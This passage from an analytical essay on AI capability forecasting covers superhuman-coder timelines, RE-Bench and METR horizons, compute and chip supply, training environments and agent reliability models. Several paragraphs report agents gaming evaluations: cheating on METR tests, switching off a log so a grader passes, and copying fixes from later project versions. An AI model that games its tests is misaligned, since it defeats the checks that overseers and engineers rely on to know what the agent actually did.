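Progress therefore runs at 1.09 times the 2024 pace at the start and 4.75 times at the end. With these inputs, 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. The last 5.5 months of progress, which are Lifland's allowance for unknown gaps, take about six weeks.

The forecasters then subtracted 1.2 months, their estimate of the delay before a company releases a new model, because RE-Bench scores come from public models. They also assumed that growth in compute would halve from 2029, when investment might be hard to increase further, and that growth in the number of human researchers would slow from about 2028. A longer list of gaps therefore adds extra time, because it pushes the milestone into years of slower growth.

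If agents saturated RE-Bench at the start of 2027, the superhuman coder would arrive in September 2028 by this arithmetic. Lifland's full simulation gave a median of December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was January 2032.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer delays

FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about the time horizon and more pessimistic about everything else. Its estimates for the other rows total 37.4 months more than Lifland's, and four rows account for 36 of those months: feedback, unknown gaps, engineering complexity, and cost and speed.

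Dan Schwarz, who took part for FutureSearch, called feedback the biggest crux. Agents attempting RE-Bench check their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts check about three times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting parameters and seeing whether the score rose. Agents can't work this way when nobody supplies a score. Lifland expected most of this weakness to disappear earlier on the ladder, since finishing a month-long project requires getting through many stretches of poor feedback. But Lifland also admitted to being repeatedly surprised by fast progress on easily scored tasks that had less effect on real work than expected.

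Schwarz gave a rough argument for a long delay. If a task takes a person six months, and researchers need about that long to produce a training example or verify a result, it is hard to see how they could build an AI for such tasks much faster. This is persuasive if agents can learn to do long projects only from other long projects. It is much weaker if skills from week-long tasks carry over. Companies can also draw on records of finished projects, which weakens it further. If the argument holds, the forecast's speed-up is also too large, because better algorithms do not make a six-month project finish sooner.

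Lifland treated engineering complexity as a matter of scale. The step up seemed equivalent to about four times as much code, or two doublings at three months each. Lifland then halved the six-month total because no other difficulty would be growing at the same time. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change in a codebase of half a million lines was different in kind from smaller changes. Its forecasters thought agents might need synthetic examples of good changes at that scale, and expected those examples to take a long time to get right.

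Forecasters disagreed about how fast costs would fall. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a median of 50 times a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold reduction takes about ten and a half months. FutureSearch expected a rate of about ten times a year, at which the same reduction would take nearly 18 months. Lifland thought costs could fall even faster than Epoch AI's rate, since agents were also learning to finish the same task with fewer tokens.

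FutureSearch thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even if people choose the research direction, a team of agents told to optimise a kernel must decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part, and how to combine the results. Its final forecast, with a median of November 2033, also allowed for government intervention, geopolitical trouble, and companies having setbacks or prioritising other products.

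### Gaps that nobody has listed

A common objection to this approach is that people are bad at listing what a job requires. They name the missing skill, and when machines acquire it, they notice another. For example, HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was once hard for language models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite it as a benchmark that saturated rapidly, with the best systems reaching almost identical scores. Companies kept employing programmers because the job includes much that short problems leave out.

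Lifland answered that the older benchmarks were more obviously unlike the job, whereas RE-Bench tasks resemble a day's work at an AI company and so should leave fewer surprises. Lifland still took the history as a warning, which is why there is a row for unknown gaps. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. A reader who thinks the past record is much worse than those shares imply can raise the estimate. Raising it to 30 months, the top of Lifland's own interval, and keeping Lifland's other estimates the same increases the sum from 42.5 months to 67, most of the way to FutureSearch's figure.

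Whether the list is missing a gap also depends on the milestone. One critic complained that it omitted the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder hardly needs this ability, since people still decide which experiments to run. That reply is fair for this milestone but would not work for the superhuman AI researcher, which has to choose the experiments itself.

The ladder itself biases forecasts toward longer timelines. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so adding one always lengthens the forecast. Someone who has thought hard about obstacles will tend to list many of them, whether or not they are large. Forecasters can account for a pleasant surprise, such as two gaps closing together, only in their estimates for gaps already on the list.

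### Guesswork and overlap

Most of the estimates are informed guesses. For the feedback gap, for example, Lifland supposed that losing the ability to keep the best of many attempts would add 1 to 18 months. Since this is only part of the way to work that is truly hard to evaluate, Lifland multiplied it by 2 to 10, then took 10% to 50% of the result because progress on earlier milestones would already have closed much of the gap. Lifland used the model o3-mini to combine these ranges and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, a range whose top is 56 times its bottom.

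Jurkovic tried to use more data. In METR's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on messy tasks shorter than an hour matched the rate a model had reached on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. A separate calculation, based on how much repeated attempts help on RE-Bench, gave a gap of 12 to 24 months, but Jurkovic expected agents to have already covered about half of it. Jurkovic still settled on a lower median of three months, partly because training on easily scored tasks might carry over well to other work.

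Defenders of the method can reply that extrapolators guess too, but less visibly. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. When forecasters list their guesses separately, other people can replace them one at a time. FutureSearch used the same published code with its own numbers, and comparing the two sets shows that the parties disagree most about feedback and hardly at all about parallel projects. Two forecasters who disagree about a single required horizon learn much less about why they disagree.

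A forecaster who estimates each skill from scratch and adds the results counts the same progress several times, because the skills overlap. An agent that can complete a month-long project, for example, has probably already learned to find its way around a large codebase, recover from vague instructions and keep several pieces of work in order. The ladder reduces this problem, since each row should contain only the extra time needed after the previous milestone. Lifland gave parallel projects just 1.4 months for this reason.

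These forecasts therefore depend heavily on how well people can judge what gaps will remain after an agent has mastered something no agent has yet done. If agents learned to handle engineering complexity and feedback in the course of mastering month-long projects, Lifland's sum would fall by nine months and FutureSearch's by more than 29. Schwarz, however, disputed how far longer horizons would solve the feedback problem.

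### Faults in the simulation

In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the simulation's code and published a long critique, which reported among other things that the code never used the RE-Bench curve. The forecasters had entered their own saturation dates, which differed considerably from the fitted result, so the benchmark data influenced the forecast only through their judgement. Lifland agreed that the curve had only informed the estimates. The published description listed the forecasters' dates, but a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced them.

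The physicist also objected to the assumed ceiling. A logistic curve fitted without that assumption levelled off near the scores models had already reached, which would have meant that agents never saturated RE-Bench. Later models scored far higher, so Lifland and Jurkovic were right to assume a high ceiling, although they could not have learned this from the data they had.

Other criticisms concern the simulation's structure. It starts its time-horizon calculation at saturation, so the forecasters had to guess what agents' horizon and doubling time would be at that future point, when they could have started from METR's present measurements. They also shortened the doubling time, partly to allow for accelerating growth, but applied the shorter time even to runs that assumed steady growth. When the physicist ran the formula for AI's contribution to research backwards to 2022, it implied a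 much larger speed-up since then than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3% to 30%.

The research speed-up matters most, because removing it moved Lifland's median about four years later. A reader could therefore accept every row of the table and still reject the published date. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. The physicist declined to offer one and recommended plans that would hold up under great uncertainty. By then Lifland had begun revising the model, which moved the forecast later. The physicist's criticisms weaken the case for the precise dates, but they don't settle whether an agent that excels at RE-Bench would still have to cross most of the listed gaps.

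### RE-Bench and the gaps since 2025

Agents improved quickly at RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles METR's released test runs and gives the share that each model passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, 97%. The pass mark is the average score of the people METR tested, which is much lower than 1.5. These figures show that agents came to beat a typical expert almost every time, but not that they matched the best one.

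Google's results come closer to the forecast's measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes giving the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each of five tasks and counting the best one wherever the agent can see its score. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. On one task, the newer model cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution.

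Another gain of the same size would bring the average to 1.50. The comparison is rough, because Google left out two tasks that need internet access and kept the two that Lifland and Jurkovic dropped, so the sets share only three tasks. Google also allowed 32 hours in total, while the forecast's curve is for 16. Still, horizons have more than tripled since February, and agents have very probably passed 1.5, as the fitted curve predicted.

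If saturation came in mid-2026, Lifland's original arithmetic puts the superhuman coder in early 2028, and FutureSearch's longer list, with the same speed-up, puts it in mid-2029. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the less demanding automated coder was January 2030, so Lifland evidently no longer relies on the April 2025 numbers.

Google's interpretation of its own scores supports the view that each remaining gap must be crossed and counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human reference solutions on RE-Bench on average, but it scored below the level at which Google DeepMind would raise an early warning that AI might soon automate the work of a whole research team. The company considers RE-Bench to cover only a narrow subset of what AI researchers do.

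Agents had not clearly crossed even the time-horizon gap by November 2026. METR's figure of about 40 hours is for 50% success, but the milestone requires about 160 hours at 80%. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's trend. That is 2.6 doublings short of the milestone, or a little over nine months at the recent rate.

Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work also offers a rough check on the next four rows, from engineering complexity to specialisation. It implies a lag of 15 to 18 months at the doubling times METR measured from 2024 onwards. Lifland's medians for the four rows add up to 12.1 months and FutureSearch's to 33.7, so the comparison supports Lifland's estimate more than FutureSearch's, unless Naam is right that the lag is growing.

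Agents show some signs of progress on feedback. RE-Bench includes one task in which the agent cannot see its score, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as well on it as the company's previous models had. This result and METR's better ratings for evaluation design are still weak evidence about month-long projects.

Cost and speed are harder to assess. Agents several times as fast as the people METR timed are still much slower than this row requires. At OpenAI, the highest daily bills for coding agents amount to nearly $6 million per working year. Such a bill may cover many agents at once, so it does not show how much one agent costs, but it suggests that companies are spending the savings from cheaper tokens on more ambitious work.

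Cheating now looks like a gap that should have had its own row. Lifland and Jurkovic had already seen it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but treated it as a measurement flaw. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that it has persisted in much stronger models. An agent that games its tests causes the most trouble on large projects with few tests, where an engineer has to read the code to find out what the agent did.

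## The view that compute and data set the pace

Forecasters can get a date from a trend line or a list of gaps without explaining why agents improve, but some start with the explanation. Developers have made better agents largely by using more chips, electricity, money and practice tasks. If agents improve only as fast as these inputs grow, progress must slow when the inputs do, and none of them can keep multiplying several times a year for long. Extending METR's trend to 2032 assumes that someone will pay for the chips needed to sustain it.

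### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this argument into a formula. They assume that an agent's time horizon depends on effective compute, here training compute times an algorithmic efficiency factor. Researchers raise that factor by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as they go. If the compute for experiments grows steadily, the efficiency factor ends up growing at a proportional rate. When total research compute grows at a rate g, the result is:

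growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Better algorithms can't make up the difference, because slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The model assumes that AI researchers can't stand in for scarce compute.

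To test whether γ is constant, the authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used much the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. The authors don't consider this decisive because it covers only two families.

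They then entered OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which implies slower growth from about 2028. In this scenario, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on its old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because agents are further from reaching them when the slowdown begins.

Both dates already look late. METR's figure of about 40 hours in November 2026 is two doublings short of a month's work. Agents would reach that level in early 2028 even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, and in the spring of 2029 if the doubling time immediately rose to 14 months. The horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as it did over the long run, without any clear rise in the growth of compute. Total compute therefore can't fully explain the faster growth, though how developers divided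 it may explain part of the difference.

### Chips, power and capital in 2026

Training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year. The table compares the growth of training compute with that of the supplies it depends on. Its figures for OpenAI and the world stock come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and those for capital spending come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tracks quarterly investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

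| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs | 5 times |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4 times |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3 times |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.84 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |

The last two rows multiply to about 2.7, close to the growth in chip sales. The quantities in the upper rows have grown faster than those in the lower rows, partly because leading developers ran each training job for longer and took a larger share of the world's chips, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

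The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

The leading labs have more room to grow by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly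 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

The four companies are still spending heavily, with more than $210 billion spent in the third quarter of 2026 and $720 billion to $740 billion planned for the year. That range is slightly lower than in July because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, so it reflects a shortage of supply rather than weaker demand.

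Chip factories may impose a firmer limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. Doubling that share would use up the rest, and growth would then depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines advanced enough. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year. Electricity is a less immediate concern, since AI chips may use 4% of the American supply by 2028. A further tenfold increase would take 40%, which would require many new power plants.

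High prices can ease some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for much faster expansion. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because each year's purchases would still add to the stock of chips. But new factories and power plants take years to build, so high prices in 2029 might add little supply before the early 2030s.

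In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training compute (power, chip manufacturing, training data and unavoidable delays inside the training process) and concluded that it could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. That has held up so far, as Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at between four and six times a year. But companies now publish so little that the largest known run is still xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold annual growth from there would require a run about 500 times as large by the start of 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest known data centre to hold about 2.5 times as many chips in January 2028 as the largest does now, so developers may have to spread single runs over several sites. The limits Epoch AI examined should matter most in the remaining years of its projection.

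### The one-time gain from reinforcement learning

While one kind of spending is a small share of a developer's budget, the developer can increase it much faster than the total. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, which added only about 1% to the cost of pretraining for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Its successor, o3, used ten times as much reinforcement learning, which brought the total training cost to about 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. The table continues the calculation.

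| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Effect on the total of another tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute cost very little, but the third is expensive. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that reinforcement learning made up most of training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

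Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts, letting o1 think 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Ord read the charts as showing that the same gain from more reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that developers have probably found more efficient methods since. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000, but they don't affect the argument about shares, which depends only on arithmetic.

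In early 2026, when horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, the post *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict a slowdown. Growth would slow during 2026 and return fully to the seven-month doubling rate in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute. Two years of fast growth would still have left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, and that gain would last. One commenter thought the horizon at 80% success had already returned to its earlier growth rate after o3.

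By November 2026 there was no clear slowdown. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was still rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 before reasoning models. The horizon took about five months to double from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, which would fit a partial slowdown, but the estimate for that model is too uncertain to show whether there was one. The prediction also extends for another year.

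Developers seem to have found other sources of progress as the easy gains dwindled. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was well above the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours gives a much larger pretraining run as the leading explanation. AI help with research probably contributed too, since Globaïa reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, this fits a pattern in which researchers notice when a method is giving diminishing returns and start looking for another. The pattern only partly supports the extrapolators, because researchers found all the past replacements while compute was growing severalfold each year.

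Developers could also move compute from experiments into training. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at three AI companies, so a developer could train a bigger model without buying more chips. This gain is also available only once, and the company would have to run fewer experiments.

### Building tasks for agents

More compute for reinforcement learning helps only if agents have suitable tasks to practise on. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the firms that supply these tasks. A supplier builds an environment, made up of the actions the agent can take and the surroundings that respond to them. It might be a software project with a failing test, or a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result.

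Most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex ones cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. These prices are low compared with the cost of chips. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. One supplier estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion.

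Suppliers struggle to make more tasks without lowering their quality, so money alone doesn't solve the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the head of one supplier says that some tasks also need experts who are very scarce. For example, teaching models to resist malicious instructions requires people who are good at writing such instructions.

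Flawed graders are especially harmful because training reinforces whatever scores well. If a supplier copies the online shop's payment system and the grader checks only that the log shows no double charges, an agent can pass by switching off the log. Training then makes the agent more likely to cheat in similar ways elsewhere. In real coding environments, models have looked up later versions of the project and copied the fix. Suppliers go through many rounds of closing such loopholes, and their customers say they care most about resistance to cheating.

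Training tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce whatever distinguished the better ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore look for tasks the model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, fewer of the existing tasks remain useful, and developers need harder ones.

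### Long tasks and scarce scores

An agent also gets feedback less often when it trains on longer tasks. If each attempt takes one minute, it gets 60 scores an hour, and if each takes ten hours, it gets 0.1. A developer can match the faster rate by running 600 copies, but has to pay for 600 times as many agent-hours and still waits ten hours for the first result. With a pass rate of 2%, the agent needs about 50 attempts for one success, which takes 500 agent-hours on the long task and less than one on the short task.

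Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares pretraining and reinforcement learning in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Late in pretraining, each token the model predicts gives it about three bits to learn from. In reinforcement learning with a pass or fail at the end, the model gets at most one bit per attempt. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and an agent may write a million on a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

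A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit of information only when the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and it carries less when the developer could have predicted it. At a 98% success rate, the average result carries only about 0.14 bits, so training an agent from fairly reliable to very reliable takes many more attempts to teach it the same amount.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. A bit of information about whether a repair worked is more useful than a bit about the wording of a careless forum comment. The essay suggests that a shortage of scores may limit the range of tasks agents learn more than how well they learn them, so that they get very good at the tasks developers chose and improve less at everything else.

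One way developers can get around the problem is to give partial credit. If a payment repair has ten parts and the grader scores each one, the agent learns more from a single attempt than it would from one overall verdict. This works only when someone can define partial success in advance, and a poorly designed intermediate score gives the agent something new to exploit.

Developers can also use a model as the grader. Judging a plan is often easier than devising one, so a model that couldn't write a good business strategy may still recognise a good one. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) argued that rough automatic scores would be good enough for much office work, including some legal writing. But it warned that relying only on a model's opinion usually fails as training grows, because the agent learns to produce what the grader scores highly.

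Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, works best where answers are easy to check. For example, a model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, separates the need for more data from two other needs. Developers may need higher-quality data, such as an expert's worked solution, or data that covers skills missing from what they have. Forethought considers gaps in coverage a plausible obstacle to automating AI research, because code is abundant but records of good research judgement are not. Quality gets harder to raise once it reaches the level of the best people, because there is no better example to copy. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not stop it.

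Sceptics whom Transformer interviewed think the delay could be much longer. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Reed thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to start with, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

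Finally, skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones, in which case agents need few scores on long tasks. Recent progress gives some evidence for this. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in 2025, and the best models have since reached about 40 hours. If the cost per score rose in proportion to task length, each score at the edge of the models' ability became more than 25 times as expensive, yet the horizon kept doubling. Either skills carried over or developers found more informative ways to score long work. However, METR's tasks mostly have dependable graders, so this progress is little evidence that agents will improve as quickly at work without them.

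### The cost of running agents

Whether an agent is cheaper than the person it would replace depends on its reliability and the time people spend checking its work, as well as the price of tokens. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the 90-minute task described earlier would cost $150. An agent that uses a million output tokens per attempt, at $10 per million, and succeeds half the time would need two attempts on average, or $20. If the engineer takes 20 minutes to check each attempt, that adds about $67. The agent is still cheaper, at about $87, but most of that is the engineer's time, so making the agent more reliable would save much more than lowering the price of tokens.

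Cost becomes a bigger constraint when agents think for much longer. OpenAI's agents wrote more than 100 billion output tokens in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which would cost $1 million at the same price. That is a low cost for proving a famous theorem but far too high for a routine repair.

Such costs fall quickly once a capability exists. Epoch AI puts the decline at roughly fivefold to tenfold a year for a fixed level of capability. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheaper models, which tend to be more brittle on other work.

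If costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, the thirtyfold reduction in the April 2025 forecast would take 18 to 25 months. FutureSearch's slower estimate now looks better than Lifland's.

A shortage of chips can hold back the spread of agents for years without delaying the most valuable uses, including AI research, because users facing limits put off their least valuable jobs first. By May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity. Pathways AI had predicted a shortage in 2025. It calculated that if each agent needed a server with eight chips, America's stock of Nvidia H100s, then a standard AI chip, could run about 125,000 agents around the clock. It called this a loose lower bound, because one server can handle many requests at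 once. At the time, OpenAI allowed customers who paid $200 a month only 120 uses of its research agent.

### How forecasters enter these limits

Forecasters usually enter compute as a growth path that bends. Lifland and Jurkovic's halving from 2029 is a sharp bend, while the newer model from Lifland and colleagues has growth slow gradually. The effect on a date depends on how close agents are to the milestone when the bend comes. Suppose compute growth drops from fourfold to 50% a year at the start of 2029, and the growth of the horizon falls in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' formula. Each doubling then takes 3.4 times as long. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026:

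| Horizon required | Doubling time until 2029 | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 7 months | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 20,000 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2029 | late 2030 |
| 20,000 hours | 7 months | early 2032 | mid-2039 |

The same slowdown causes no delay in the first row and a delay of more than seven years in the last. This is one reason forecasters with similar early dates can have very different late ones. 80,000 Hours reasons the same way about transformative AI. It gives roughly a 40% chance that such AI arrives in the next few years, 30% that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

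How much the cost of running agents affects a forecast depends mainly on the milestone chosen. The definition of a superhuman coder limits the compute that agents may use, so high running costs delay that milestone more than they delay the automated coder.

Forecasting models seldom include a separate term for data. The model from Lifland and colleagues implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In August 2026 Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, and he moved the forecast later partly for this reason. The best argument for a larger adjustment is that scores on long tasks are scarce, which could make it harder to train agents for month-long projects than it was for week-long ones.

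## The view that reliability and adoption set the pace

A company may have an agent that can do a task but not trust it to do the task alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are closely associated with the view that this gap between ability and trust, along with the slow pace of organisational change, limits what agents achieve. If they are right, most firms would still work much as before even if developers had all the chips and training tasks they wanted.

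*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their research, distinguishes between AI that helps a person and AI that replaces one. An engineer reads a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so the assistant can be wrong fairly often and still save time. When an unattended agent issues refunds, every mistake reaches a customer. The authors think companies need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% (three to five "nines") from agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there.

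They see reliability as a problem for the companies that turn models into products. Even a fully reliable agent would then take time to spread because of human, social and organisational obstacles. They suggest that unreliability is one reason agents have had only gradual economic effects while their benchmark scores have risen fast.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would need to average no more than about one mistake per thousand steps.

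Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built a model of METR's results on this idea. Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, then:

success = 2^(−t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Under this model, an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

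The 80% horizon is then 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly METR's latest figure, would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months. In this model, compounding error therefore delays dependable agents but doesn't rule them out unless horizons stop growing.

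### Repaired errors and clustered errors

Real agents fix some of their mistakes. If the agent in the 100-step example fixes nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent's chance of success rises from 37% to 90%.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026, describes this happening on large software projects. The agents wrote their own tests and kept changing the program until it passed them. They often made poor decisions, but few were fatal, because the agents could keep working. On two projects they completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work, although the code was low quality.

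Even so, the post forecast a large gap between what agents could do sometimes and what they could do reliably. For well-specified software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Agents' ability to repair their mistakes seems to have increased the length of the tasks they can finish far more than it has increased their reliability.

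Errors are also not independent, which is why GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. When an agent lacks something a task requires, trying again doesn't help. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step wrong on one task in a hundred and every step right on the others. It would get 99% of steps right and finish 99% of its tasks, instead of the 37% it would finish if its errors were independent. A company could use such an agent safely if it knew which tasks to withhold.

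Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. One way to write it is:

success = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls the longer an agent has worked without failing. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaces the original hypothesis with this one and puts κ at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

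The pattern is clear in human results. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour ones. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but Ord had pointed out another possible cause. The data combine people of different ability, and the weaker ones fail early, so the average risk of failure falls among those still working, even if nobody recovers from mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on agents' results.

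A falling hazard rate improves an agent's chances on very long tasks and worsens them on short ones. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an agent has a 25% chance of finishing an 80-hour task under the constant rate and 35% when κ is 0.6. The table covers high success rates, and its last column uses METR's logistic curve with the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.7).

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
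|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
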